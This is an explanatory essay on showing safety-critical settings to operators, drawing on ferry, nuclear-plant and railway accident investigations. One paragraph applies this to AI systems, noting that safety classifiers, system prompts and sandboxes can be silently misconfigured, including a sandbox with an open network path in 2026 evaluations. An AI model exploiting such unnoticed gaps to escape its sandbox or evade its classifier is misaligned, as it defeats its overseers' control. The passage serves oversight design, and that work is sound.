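# Making safety-critical settings visible to the operators of automated systems

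## Why operators need to see safety-critical settings

Automated systems, from ferries and power stations to software, run under settings that people choose in advance, such as whether a door is closed, a valve is open, an alarm is on or a network connection is blocked. A setting is safety-critical if getting it wrong can cause serious harm or remove a protection against it. Operators, the people who run or supervise the system and can act on what they see, often work far from the component that holds the setting, so they depend on an indication of its current state. Much of the evidence on when operators need an indication, and on what makes it trustworthy, comes from accident investigations.

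### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with her bow doors open, flooded, and capsized just outside the harbour. The British government's accident record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation, which the record includes, had confirmed 188 deaths when it was published in 1987. The ship was a roll-on/roll-off ferry, or ro-ro, on which vehicles drive in at one end and out at the other. Such ships have no walls across the vehicle deck, because walls would block the traffic. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, warned in a background paper (IMO 1997) that water can enter this huge open deck very rapidly.

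The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The boatswain, probably the last person on the vehicle deck, did not close them because it was not his duty. The chief officer had a written instruction to make sure the doors were secure, but Sheen found that officers had come to read it as an instruction to make sure someone was at the controls. When Parliament debated the findings, the opposition member Peter Snape pointed out that the ship had sailed with three officers instead of the usual four, which gave the chief officer one job at the bow doors and another on the bridge at the same time (Hansard, 1987).

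The master, David Lewry, knew none of this. He could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no lamp or dial there showed their position. A standing order required heads of department to report anything that would make the ship unready for sea. If the master had received no such report by sailing time, he was to assume that the ship was ready in all respects. Lewry received no report, so he sailed on that assumption.

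The ferry left her berth at 18:05 with her doors open and passed the outer mole at 18:24. As she picked up speed, water poured onto the vehicle deck and made her unstable, and she capsized about four minutes after passing the mole. The people on the bridge had nearly twenty minutes in which they could have stopped her, but they did not know the doors were open.

### The request for door lights

The company had notice of the problem. In October 1983 a sister ship, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, had left Dover with her bow and stern doors open after her assistant boatswain fell asleep. *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the inquiry counted five known sailings with open bow doors before the disaster and found that the company had reacted to none of them.

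In June 1985 the master of the *Pride* wrote to the management ashore that nothing on the bridge showed whether the bow and stern doors were closed. He considered these the most important watertight doors on the ship. The run from the berth to the open sea was short at both ends of the crossing, so a delay in closing them could matter. The bridge already had a mimic panel, a diagram of the ship with indicator lamps, and he proposed adding lamps for these doors.

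A senior manager circulated the memorandum for comment, and Sheen printed the replies. One colleague wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Another assumed that the man who shut the doors would tell the bridge if there was a problem. A third asked whether the masters needed an indicator to tell them whether "the deck storekeeper is awake and sober". A master repeated the request in 1986 and got a more considered refusal. The manager who replied saw no need to monitor the stern door from the bridge as well, because the seaman closing the doors stood at the control panel and watched them close.

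The company fitted the lights to the sister ships within days of the disaster, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the earlier delay. Sheen concluded that if the managers had given the 1985 suggestion the thought it deserved, it was at least possible that the lights would have been in place by early 1986, and they might well have prevented the disaster. This is a judge's opinion about a single ship, and it assumes that somebody would have looked at the panel.

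### The argument that someone is already responsible

The managers' case against the lamps was better than the way they put it. Closing the doors was a simple task assigned to one named person, and he saw the doors as he closed them, which is better evidence than a lamp fed by a switch. The officers above him had a duty to check and to report trouble. A lamp can fail, and one that shows "closed" when a door is open is worse than no lamp, because people will trust it. A crew with lamps to watch may also stop going to look at the doors, though none of the managers made this argument.

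These arguments hold only when the man does his job. The lamp is redundant on those sailings, but it is there for the sailing when he fails to, because then nobody is at the controls, sees the doors, or knows of any trouble to report. The manager who asked about the storekeeper was presumably joking, but the officers on the bridge had no way to find out the answer to his question.

A little probability shows how weak the standing order was. Let *p* be the chance that the assigned person fails to close the doors, and *r* the chance that someone reports the failure when it happens. If nobody raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the doors are open when the master has heard nothing:

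*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

If every failure were reported, *r* would be 1 and silence would mean the doors were closed. But the person best placed to report an open door is the one whose absence left it open, so *r* is close to zero, the expression reduces to *p*, and the master learns almost nothing from silence. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a thousand. A ferry that sails three times a day makes about a thousand sailings a year, so it would put to sea with open doors about once a year on average. If a switch on the door misreads an open door as closed one time in a hundred, for reasons unrelated to the crew, the panel will show "closed" while the door is open on about one sailing in 100,000.

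The *Herald* had more than one layer of checking, but the layers depended on each other. The chief officer checked that a man was at the controls, and the master took silence from below as proof that the men there had done their work. Neither checked that the doors were closed. A switch on the doors can corrode or slip out of line, but its reading doesn't depend on a crewman staying awake or on an officer who has to be on the bridge fifteen minutes before sailing. Adding another person who relied on the same silence would have helped much less.

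An indicator could still give operators false reassurance. That is an objection to badly made indicators, though, and the authorities who wrote the rules after 1987 addressed it in the indicators' design.

### The rule on door indicators

Three days after the capsize, a peer in the House of Lords asked the government to consider warning lights on the bridges of these ships (Hansard, 1987). On 24 July, the day Sheen delivered his findings, the Transport Secretary, Paul Channon, announced that he would make indicator lights and television cameras covering the vehicle deck compulsory on every ro-ro passenger ship using British ports, whatever its flag. The *Herald* had broken no rule by lacking this equipment. Channon told the House that the court had found that her construction met the statutory requirements and that she held a valid safety certificate (Hansard, 1987).

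Britain then took its proposals to IMO, whose safety committee endorsed them in April 1988, as a minister reported in Hansard (1988). IMO's *Resolution MSC.11(55)* (1988) contains the text, which amended the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The amendment came into force on 22 October 1989, according to the United Nations' treaty record, *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* (1990).

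The rule covers shell doors, loading doors and any other closures that could cause major flooding if left open or badly secured. The bridge must have an indicator for each one that shows if it is "not fully closed or not secured", since a door can be shut but unlatched. The system must also be fail-safe, so a fault in the indicator, such as a broken wire, must trigger the warning. Its power supply must be independent of the one that moves and locks the doors, so that the crew can still check the doors if the door machinery loses power.

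Britain's own version, in *The Merchant Shipping (Passenger Ship Construction) Regulations* (1998), is more specific. It requires a green lamp and a red lamp for each opening on a bridge panel. The green lamp lights only when the door is both closed and secured, and the red lamp lights in every other case. The advantage of two lamps over one is that if both are dark, the crew can tell that something is wrong with the panel and won't assume the door is secure.

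Ships built from 1 July 1997 also need an audible alarm that sounds if the ship leaves harbour with a door open or insecure, or if a door comes open during the voyage. There is a practical reason to trigger the alarm when the ship leaves harbour rather than when she leaves the berth. Channon had mentioned berths where the shape prevented a ship from closing her loading doors until she had pulled away. At such a berth, an alarm triggered by departure would sound on every normal sailing, and the crew would soon learn to ignore it. For the same reason, a check at the quay could not have shown whether the doors were closed at sea.

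IMO also required television or a leak detector to show the bridge when water was coming in through the doors. A leak detector responds only after water is on board, whereas a door lamp shows that a door is open while the deck is still dry.

### Configuration state and the three values of a setting

A system has both a process state and a configuration state. Process state is what the system is doing at the moment, such as its speed, its temperature, its engine's revolutions or the depth of water on a deck. Configuration state is the set of settings that determine how the system will behave. The position of a ship's bow door is part of the configuration state because it determines what will happen when the bow wave rises.

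An operator who is wrong about a system's configuration will misread even accurate information about the process. Lewry's decision to gather speed would have been right if the ferry's doors had been closed. Engineers call this a mode error, an action that suits the mode the operator believes is active but not the one that actually is. Better instruments for speed or heading would not have helped him.

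Identifying a wrong setting means comparing two of three values. The intended setting is the value that the responsible people decided on. The commanded setting is the value last sent to the equipment or software. The setting in force is the value that governs the system's behaviour now. On the *Herald*, the intended setting for the doors was "closed". The last command had opened them for unloading at Zeebrugge, and they were still open. The commanded setting therefore matched the setting in force, and a display that compared only those two values would not have shown a fault.

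The actual setting can also differ from the intended one because equipment fails to carry out a correct command, as with the stuck valve in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. To catch both kinds of mismatch, a display has to read the setting in force and compare it with the intended one. Reading the setting from the component that uses it is called readback. The switches on a ferry's bow doors are a simple form of readback.

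A ship can sink even when all three values agree. IMO describes the loss of the *Straitsman*, whose crew opened the stern door as she approached land, unaware that the door sill was below the waterline. They intended the door to be open and knew that it was, so a door lamp would have given them no new information. They lacked a piece of process state, the depth at which the ship was floating.

### Why a wrong setting stays hidden

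A mistake in steering a ship is visible within seconds because the ship goes the wrong way, but a mistake in configuring an automated system often produces no sign at all. A wrong setting stays hidden when the system behaves exactly as it would with the right one in all ordinary conditions, and differs only in rare ones. Operators then cannot tell which setting is in force by watching the system in ordinary use, however closely, so they have to check the setting itself.

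The *Herald* behaved like any other ferry while she manoeuvred inside the harbour, and her open doors began to matter only as she gathered speed. The *Seaspeed Dora*, another ship on IMO's list, capsized in 1977 with an open bunkering door, which is used for taking on fuel. The open door did no harm until the cargo moved and tilted the ship far enough for water to enter through it.

Hidden errors also make unsafe practices look safe. The company's ships had already sailed with open bow doors and returned safely, and each such voyage could seem to show that the arrangements worked. Counting losses would not have corrected that impression. IMO cites Lloyd's Register figures for 1994 showing that passenger ro-ros were lost at a rate of 2.3 per thousand ships, the same as the average for all ships. But the losses were far deadlier, with accidents to these ships accounting for 1,544 of the 4,583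 lives lost at sea between 1989 and 1994, about a third.

Prosecutors later ran into the same difficulty when they charged the company and several individuals with manslaughter, on the ground that there had been an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with her doors open and capsize. The case collapsed after 27 days. The Los Angeles Times, in *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, reported the judge's reason, which was that the risk had not been obvious to any of these people until the ferry capsized. That may be too generous to the company as a whole, since masters in its fleet had seen enough of the danger to ask for lights. But it is believable that the risk was not obvious to people who had watched the same routine end safely many times.

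### Live displays, interlocks and bypasses

The masters wanted a live display, an indication that is updated from the system during operation without anyone having to ask for a report. A master who has to telephone the vehicle deck to check the doors will do so only when he already suspects a problem, and a hidden error gives him no reason to suspect one. A checklist signed at the berth describes the doors only as they were when someone signed it. A displayed value that was once correct but is no longer being updated is a stale value, and it is dangerous because it looks the same as a current one.

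A designer can also take the decision away from the operator with an interlock, a mechanism that prevents operation while a setting is wrong. An interlock that kept the propellers from turning while the bow doors were open would have held the *Herald* at her berth even if nobody looked at a panel. It would also have prevented ferries from leaving berths where the doors could not close while the ship was docked, so crews there would have needed a way to bypass it.

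A bypass deliberately, and usually temporarily, disables a protection or alarm, such as an interlock. Bypasses are often legitimate, and technicians can hardly test some protections without one. During the work, the intended setting is "off". When the work ends, the intended setting becomes "on", but the actual setting stays "off" until the person assigned to change it does so. That person may be asleep, busy, or under the impression that a colleague has already done it. Operators of a system with an interlock therefore still need a display that shows whether the interlock is active.

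### The counterparts in AI systems

AI systems also have safety-critical settings, held in software. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending requests. A system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before a user's messages. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and can block them. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what the software inside it can reach. The prompt, classifier or sandbox can be set up wrongly for months without disturbing ordinary work. An agent does harmless tasks just as well with the classifier switched off, and a sandbox with an open network path seems sealed until something uses the path, as happened in the misconfigured AI evaluations of 2026. Unlike with a bow door, several people and programs may each set part of the configuration. The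 operator therefore needs to see the effective configuration, meaning the settings that result once defaults, policies, overrides and user choices have all taken effect.

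## Deciding which settings need a live display

An automated system usually has far more settings than its operators can watch. Displaying all of them would make the few that matter hard to find, so the designer has to choose which to show. In most cases, the designer can decide by asking how bad the result would be if the setting were wrong, whether anything else would reveal the error before it does harm, whether the setting can change during operation or maintenance, and whether the operator can act on the information in time.

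### The four questions

The designer should first consider how severe the harm could be, because every live display takes some of the operators' attention and only serious harm justifies that. The designer should judge the harm under the conditions in which the protection has to work, and should trace what else depends on the setting, because a setting that looks minor can stop other safety equipment from working. The owner of the River Bend nuclear station in Louisiana and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disagreed about both. *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (Schwencer, 1984) set out the NRC staff's position. Nuclear plants duplicate their safety equipment in separate sets called trains. Workers at River Bend could take one train of the standby cooling water out of service without triggering a warning for the emergency diesel generator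 that depended on it. The owner argued that the generator could still run on the ordinary water supply. The staff agreed that it might, but the plant's accident analysis assumed a loss of outside electrical power, and nobody could count on the ordinary supply in that case.

A live display is also worth little if operators can already detect the error from another signal. If a wrong setting makes a temperature rise within a minute, and the operator has ten minutes to respond, the thermometer gives enough warning. The other signal must come early enough and be independent of whatever caused the error. Designers can often test for such a signal by choosing a wrong setting on a simulator or during a shutdown, running the system as usual, and checking whether any existing instrument reads differently.

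A setting that cannot change needs checking only once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this distinction in its rules for mammography machines, some of which release the compressed breast automatically after the exposure. Such a machine must let staff override the release, and it must display the override status continuously. If staff never disable the automatic release, the agency accepts a permanent label on the panel instead. Deciding whether a setting can change involves considering maintenance, restarts and software updates as well as operation, because a restart or update can return the setting to its default.

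Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the information. The master of the *Herald* had nearly twenty minutes and the authority to stop his ship. Hidden errors often last for months, so there is usually time to correct them, but some people will see a warning and do nothing. When the US government required tyre-pressure warnings in new cars, it expected 90 percent of drivers to reinflate their tyres in response. It forecast that the warnings would prevent 119 to 121 deaths a year once all new light vehicles had them (Federal Register, 2005). Tyre pressure is a condition of the car and not a setting, but designers of configuration displays should also allow for operators who don't respond.

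A setting needs a live display if a wrong value could do serious harm, would otherwise stay hidden, can arise during operation or maintenance, and leaves the operator time to act. If the harm is slight, a log entry is enough. If the operator could not act in time, the designer needs not a display but an interlock or a design that makes the wrong value impossible.

### The American rule for nuclear plants

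American nuclear regulators have the most developed rule for this choice. It began with Standard 279 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which covers reactor protection systems. Section 4.13 requires an indication in the control room whenever someone has bypassed a protective action or deliberately made it inoperative. The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then explained how to comply in Regulatory Guide 1.47, which the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* dates to May 1973.

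Duplicate trains of equipment let workers take one out for testing while another stands ready, so bypasses are common. Operators may forget that one train is bypassed and then disable the other too, or rely on equipment that cannot run in an emergency.

The guide calls for automatic indication when a bypass meets three conditions together:

- It disables a redundant part of the protection system, of the equipment that this system controls, or of a supporting system that they need.
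- The plant expects it to happen more than once a year.
- The plant expects it to happen at times when the affected system normally has to be operable.

The guide applies whether or not something else would reveal the bypass. Emergency equipment is idle almost all the time, so a disabled pump looks the same as a working one until there is an accident.

Schwencer applied the once-a-year condition broadly, counting routine tests that put the system out of action and tests of supporting systems. But a count of bypasses doesn't measure how long each one lasts. A five-minute test every week disables a train for about four hours a year and meets the condition, while a month-long repair every other year disables it for an average of about fifteen days a year and does not. The best defence of the threshold is probably that a month-long repair has a plan and a permit and many people know about it,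 whereas people finish a weekly test without thinking. Where automatic indication of a bypass was impractical or too expensive, the staff thought it might be enough for operators to switch on a system-level indicator by hand, provided that they tested the system before returning it to service.

The NRC issued a revised guide in 2010. *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010) describes it as one acceptable method of complying with the regulations, so a plant may propose another. The revised guide endorses the 1991 edition of IEEE Standard 603, and the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found in November 2015 that the guide needed no changes. The binding text is a regulation that the NRC wrote after the Three Mile Island accident, which requires the applicants it covers to provide "automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems".

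### Indicating a system or its components

A designer can show a protection's status for the whole system or for each component. River Bend did both. Each emergency system had one window on the alarm panel that lit up and sounded an alarm when the system was out of service. A grid of small lamps under the window showed the component or cause.

The NRC staff did not accept component lamps alone. An operator looking at separate pump and valve lamps still has to work out whether the system as a whole would run. NUREG/CR-3621, a study of status monitoring that Schwencer attached to his letter, lists this kind of reasoning among the most error-prone tasks. With a system-level indicator, the operator doesn't have to do it. A train is ready only if its pump, valves, control power and cooling water are all ready, so the loss of any one of them should light the warning.

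That logic has to include supporting systems even when they have their own indicators. At River Bend, the standby cooling water served the diesel generator, the system that removes heat after shutdown, and the emergency core cooling. The staff wanted a bypass of one train of the water supply to trigger a warning for every system that depended on it. A single closed valve then lights several windows, which is a drawback, but the operator can see what the plant has lost.

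The staff accepted the owner's distinction between inoperable systems, which cannot run at all, and degraded systems, which can run only with help from ordinary equipment. They agreed that operators should be able to tell the two apart. The owner offered to mark degraded systems with spare lamps that operators would switch on by hand, following a procedure. The staff liked the lamps but wanted the plant's own signals to switch them on, because people who update status boards by hand make many errors. They thought the change would not have needed much rewiring.

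The NRC had already commissioned work on this. A 1981 study, NUREG/CR-2278, examined the requirements for monitoring the status of engineered safety features, the systems that limit the damage in an accident. The NRC's *Task I.D*, a record of the control-room proposals that followed Three Mile Island, lists the study under an item on plant status and post-accident monitoring that resulted in new requirements. NUREG/CR-3621 then examined how operators did the monitoring. It concluded that written procedures reduced memory errors but not all other kinds of error. Existing monitoring systems helped, but none made errors less likely in every task.

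The study's acceptance criteria distinguish sensibly between systems and components. The display should show the status of each safety system, train by train, in every mode of operation. It need not always show the status of each component, but when a system is out of service, the operator should be able to find the responsible component quickly. The display should also account for components without sensors, such as valves that workers set by hand. According to the study, fitting sensors to all of them was impractical, so people would have to report those changes. Under the criteria, these updates should reach the control room as soon as possible.

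### The NRC's estimate of benefit and cost

After Three Mile Island, the NRC considered requiring older plants to install bypass indication if they had not committed to Regulatory Guide 1.47. This proposal was Item I.D.3, "Safety System Status Monitoring", of the control-room task. The NRC's figures for it are separate from those for design reviews and other control-room equipment.

The analysts assumed that the new indication would cut operator errors by about 2 percent on average. They applied this assumption to risk models of two reactors, Oconee-3 and Grand Gulf-1, and found that the yearly chance of a core melt would fall by 8.7 in ten million at Oconee and 3.9 in ten million at Grand Gulf. Across 71 reactors over their remaining lives, the public would avoid about 12,000 man-rem, a measure of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed. The total cost was $48.6 million.

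The cost is about $4,000 per man-rem avoided. Multiplying the core-melt figures by the reactors' remaining years gives about 0.0014 core melts prevented across the group, or roughly $35 billion per core melt prevented. The NRC gave the item medium priority and closed it without new requirements.

The estimate depends on an assumed 2 percent reduction in errors. The NRC warned that the true improvement could vary widely, and that the indication might have no discernible effect in some plants. If the reduction were 10 percent, each man-rem would cost about $800. The NRC also expected maintenance and testing errors to cause less downtime of safety systems, but it listed this among additional considerations and gave no separate figure. One more indicator changes a nuclear plant's overall risk very little because the plant has many other layers of protection. The same indicator could be worth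 far more in a system with a single layer.

Installation would have cost $644,500 a plant, of which only $10,000 was for the alarms and indicators in the control room. The largest single item, at $300,000, was for electrical penetrations, which carry cables through the wall of the reactor's containment. Most of the money would have gone on getting a signal from the equipment to the panel, which is a good reason for other industries, too, to plan the signals while a system is still being designed.

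### How long an error lasts

A simple calculation shows what a display can add to periodic testing. Suppose that a protection ends up wrongly disabled λ times a year, and that each error lasts an average of *D* years before someone corrects it. As long as errors are rare, the fraction of time without the protection is approximately

λ × *D*

Suppose an error occurs once in ten years on average (0.1 times a year) and only an annual test can find it. The error is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so it lasts half a year on average, and the protection is unavailable 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent of the time. If a display reveals the error within 8 hours, the protection is unavailable at most 0.1 × 8/8,760, or about 0.009 percent, of the time. These illustrative figures assume that someone corrects the error as soon as it is found.

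| How people find the error | Average duration | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Annual test | 6 months | 5% |
| Monthly inspection | half a month | 0.4% |
| Daily check | 12 hours | 0.014% |
| Display, every error found in 8 hours | 8 hours | 0.009% |
| Display, one error in ten missed until the annual test | about 19 days | 0.5% |

A daily check does nearly as well as the display if people do it faithfully. The bottom row shows that if operators miss one error in ten, the share of drivers the US government expected to ignore a tyre warning, the display performs slightly worse than a reliable monthly inspection. Shortening the 8 hours to one minute would then achieve almost nothing, because the missed errors account for nearly all of the lost protection. Designers should therefore focus on getting people to notice and respond.

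An annual test looks even worse if the test itself causes the error. Schwencer reported that workers too often returned safety systems to service when the systems were not operable. Suppose the crew forgets to switch the protection back on after one test in ten. The protection then stays off until the next test, so it is missing 10 percent of the time. Testing every month would not help, because each error would last a twelfth as long but there would be twelve times as many. A display, or a separate check soon after each test, would let the crew find the error without waiting for the next test.

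The chance of harm also depends on how often the protection has to act. If it is needed once in twenty years, a protection that is missing 5 percent of the time will be missing when needed about once in 400 years. This assumes that errors and emergencies are unrelated, which is optimistic where the same maintenance work can both disable a protection and start an accident.

### When another measure is better

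Removing the wrong state by design is the best choice if nobody ever has a legitimate reason to use it. Operators then have nothing to watch for and no extra display competing for their attention. The US pollution rule for refinery bypass lines, pipes that can carry waste gas around the treatment equipment, comes close to this. In the text reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, the options include bolting a solid plate across the pipe and locking or sealing the valve. Either way, someone must still inspect the device every month, since a worker with a spanner can remove a plate.

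An interlock suits a state that is sometimes necessary but must never occur during a particular operation, especially when harm would follow faster than a person could react. But an interlock can stop the system when stopping is dangerous, and crews will look for a way around it if it hinders their work. A display is better when the right response depends on circumstances. For example, an operator who learns that one cooling train is out of service may reasonably keep the plant running and postpone work on the other train.

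An alarm, unlike a display, interrupts the operator. The interruption is worthwhile when an error needs correcting soon and the operator may be looking elsewhere. For a planned bypass that lasts all day, a steady lamp is better, because an alarm that keeps sounding gives the crew no new information. Many designs reasonably use both, with a sound when the protection turns off and a lamp that stays lit until it turns back on.

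Checklists cost little to introduce and work well for settings that change only at known moments, such as before departure or after a repair. They also cover hand-set valves and other components without sensors. But they reveal an error only when someone next goes through the list, and adding a second checker had discouraging results in the United States. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required procedures for independent verification of safety equipment, yet Schwencer still found an excessive rate of errors several years later. The causes included inadequate procedures and staff failing to follow procedures. The NRC had also warned plants about people disabling the wrong unit, train or system. Someone at the wrong pump can still complete a checklist, but an automatic display in the control room would show which train had just gone out of service.

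Every live display takes some of the operators' attention. Suppose that a panel covers 200 settings, that each setting goes wrong 0.1 times a year on average, and that each indicator gives one false warning a year. Operators will see 220 warnings a year, of which 20, or one in 11, will be real. If the designer adds 200 settings that go wrong only 0.01 times a year, with the same rate of false warnings, the panel gains 200 false warnings and two real ones, and only about one warning in 19 is real. If the extra false warnings lead operators to dismiss three of the original 20 real ones, and all the errors are equally serious, the larger panel protects people less well than the smaller one, because it adds only two real warnings.

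## Displaying the setting in force, not a command or an old copy

After choosing which settings to show, the designer must decide where each displayed value comes from, and the easiest source is often the wrong one. A lamp wired to the control circuit shows the last command, even if the equipment did not respond. A screen that keeps the last value it received will keep showing that value after the setting has changed. If several machines each hold a copy of a setting, a display with one entry for all of them can hide the copy that differs. Investigators have found these faults at a nuclear plant, on a railway and at a stockbroker.

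### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators then removed less heat from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the water's pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

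A light in the control room showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The intended and commanded settings were both "closed", but the setting in force was "open".

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water (roughly 120 cubic metres), more than a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line. Steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the tank where the operators read the level, so the system looked too full. The operators were therefore draining water on purpose and had cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling the system. These actions, which would have been reasonable if the system had been full and the valve closed, helped uncover as much as two-thirds of the reactor core, which overheated. A backup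 valve in the same line could have stopped the leak at any time. If the operators had known to close it early, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience to the plant's owner.

The light could not have warned them that the valve was stuck open. The power is off whether the valve has closed or stuck, so the light looks the same in both cases. Suppose, for illustration, that such a valve sticks open one time in fifty. An operator who checks the light should still put the chance of an open valve at one in fifty. The light could show only a different fault, a control circuit that had failed to cut the power.

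### Indirect evidence of the open valve

Other instruments responded to the leak. The pipe leading away from the valve grew hot, and under one of the plant's procedures, a pipe temperature of 200°F (93°C) indicated that the valve was open. Recorded temperatures reached 285°F (141°C). But the pipe normally ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of about 200°F. He attributed the higher temperature to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. That explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes but became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building, and at 4:15 a disc burst on the tank into which the valve discharged. The operators had to infer the valve's position from these effects, and about a hundred alarms had gone off within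 minutes.

The operators also missed an accurate indication in the control room. Valves on both emergency feedwater lines were closed, so the emergency pumps could not get water to the steam generators. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, so better sensors would not have helped. A maintenance tag covered one light, and no one knows why the operators missed the other. It took eight minutes for an operator to find the closed valves and open them. Workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it distracted the crew from the relief valve.

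The NRC's first response was to make better use of the instruments that plants already had. Seventeen days after the accident, its *Review of Operational Errors And System Misalignments* (1979) ordered owners of Westinghouse-designed reactors to write new procedures. The procedures had to list the indications that could show an open relief valve, such as pipe temperature or tank pressure. They also had to instruct operators to close the backup valve by hand if the pressure fell below the point at which the relief valve should have shut. Operators were not to base a decision on a single indication when others could confirm it.

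These procedures needed no new equipment, so plants could adopt them quickly. But even with them, the crew at Three Mile Island would still have had a plausible explanation for the hot pipe. The NRC later required control rooms to show directly whether relief and safety valves were open or closed, so operators don't have to infer this from pipe temperature.

### The lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line

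A display can also show the right value at first and then fail to update when the setting changes. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains one such failure on a railway in Wales, down to the level of the software.

The line has no trackside signals. A computer at the control centre in Machynlleth, called the radio block centre, radios each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the cab. At the time, signallers entered temporary speed restrictions at a terminal, and a server passed them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven restrictions, all of which slowed trains near level crossings so that people had enough time to see them coming.

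Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted automatically, as it was programmed to do when two trains' permissions conflicted. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. This time it came back without the seven speed restrictions. The signallers' terminal showed all seven with green flags, which meant "in force", and at about 23:19 the staff let normal running resume. Three trains crossed the affected line the next morning without any driver reporting a fault. At about 10:02, when the restrictions had been missing for nearly eleven hours, a fourth train passed at roughly 80 km/h through a stretch where the limit was 30 km/h. Its driver then reported a problem with his display. Nobody was hurt.

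The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in non-volatile memory and temporary ones in volatile memory, which is erased by a restart. The server therefore had to resend the temporary restrictions after each restart. This was done by one thread of the server's software, a part of the program that runs alongside other parts. The same thread also compared the restrictions reported by the radio block centre with the signallers' entries and sent the result to the terminal.

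That thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted entry in the server's database. The radio block centre therefore received no restrictions after the restart, and the terminal, which received no signal that they were missing, kept showing the earlier flags. RAIB could not prove that corruption was the cause, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten logs while restoring the service. But engineers reproduced the failure on a replica by stopping the thread, and found no other fault that matched what had happened.

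Before letting trains run, the signallers had to compare the flags with a printed list and then click a button to unlock the radio block centre. The software should have enabled this button only if the restrictions in the radio block centre matched the signallers' entries, but with the thread stopped, it enabled the button anyway. The screen matched the printed list because the list gave the intended settings and the screen showed an old copy of the settings in force.

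The server did show an error message, but only briefly and on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The message read "unknown exception", which neither the signallers' training nor the user manual explained. The flags also gave a clue, but the signallers had not been instructed to watch them return. After a normal restart the flags disappeared and came back one by one, whereas with the thread stopped they all came back together, already green.

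### A check that shared the failure

European specifications required the system to manage speed limits to safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels, or about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The server met only level 2. Its designers at Ansaldo STS relied on the signallers' visual check to make up the difference, which could work only if the screen and the upload failed independently.

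Let *p* be the chance that the upload fails after a restart. Let *β* be the share of those failures that also make the screen falsely show success, and let *q* be the chance that the screen is false for some unrelated reason. The chance that the restrictions are missing while the screen shows them is

*p* × [*β* + (1 − *β*) × *q*]

RAIB published no estimate of *p* or *q*, but suppose for illustration that both are one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, *β* is zero and the dangerous combination occurs once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If the same fault always causes both failures, *β* is 1 and the combination occurs about once in 90 years. Even if only one upload failure in ten also falsifies the screen, the interval is about 900 years. Making the rest of the screen more reliable barely changes that interval, so the designer gains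 far more by removing what the two functions share.

The server's programmers probably did not know this. RAIB found that neither the system requirements nor the software requirements called for the feedback to take a different path from the upload. Engineers in France had written the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain built the software from them. Neither the hazard analysis nor the tests covered the failure of a single thread.

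The requirements said that the terminal should refresh the restrictions cyclically, but in the finished software the thread sent data only when something had changed. A stopped thread therefore looked the same as a period with no changes. The server also exchanged a message with the terminal and with the radio block centre every half-second, and an alarm sounded if either link went silent. Both links kept working after the thread stopped, so no alarm sounded. RAIB concluded that either a separate path for the feedback or a monitor on the thread itself would have prevented the loss of the restrictions.

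### Keeping a setting through a restart

The high-speed line from Paris towards Strasbourg was going to use a similar server, and its radio block centre was also going to use volatile memory. Track maintenance staff entered the temporary restrictions from a terminal well away from the signallers. After every restart, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to check the restrictions and unlock the system. To avoid this inconvenience, the engineers moved the restrictions into non-volatile memory. They had not noticed the shared failure, but their change removed the danger it posed after a restart.

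The same change could have been made to the Cambrian equipment even after it entered service. Ansaldo STS told RAIB that it had not considered this necessary, because the signallers already checked the restrictions after a restart. That check was faulty, and the change would have given better protection.

RAIB recommended that the supplier, by then called Hitachi STS, provide a technical solution that met level 4 and no longer depended on procedures. Until then, staff at first re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent a test train to confirm them. Later they checked the upload after a second, deliberate restart and verified it with a data logger connected to the system's internal communication lines. Maintenance staff also confirmed every day that the restrictions were reaching trains. In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart (2024)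 reported for the Office of Rail and Road, the British regulator, that the line had used non-volatile memory since May 2022 and that tests had shown the original failure could no longer occur.

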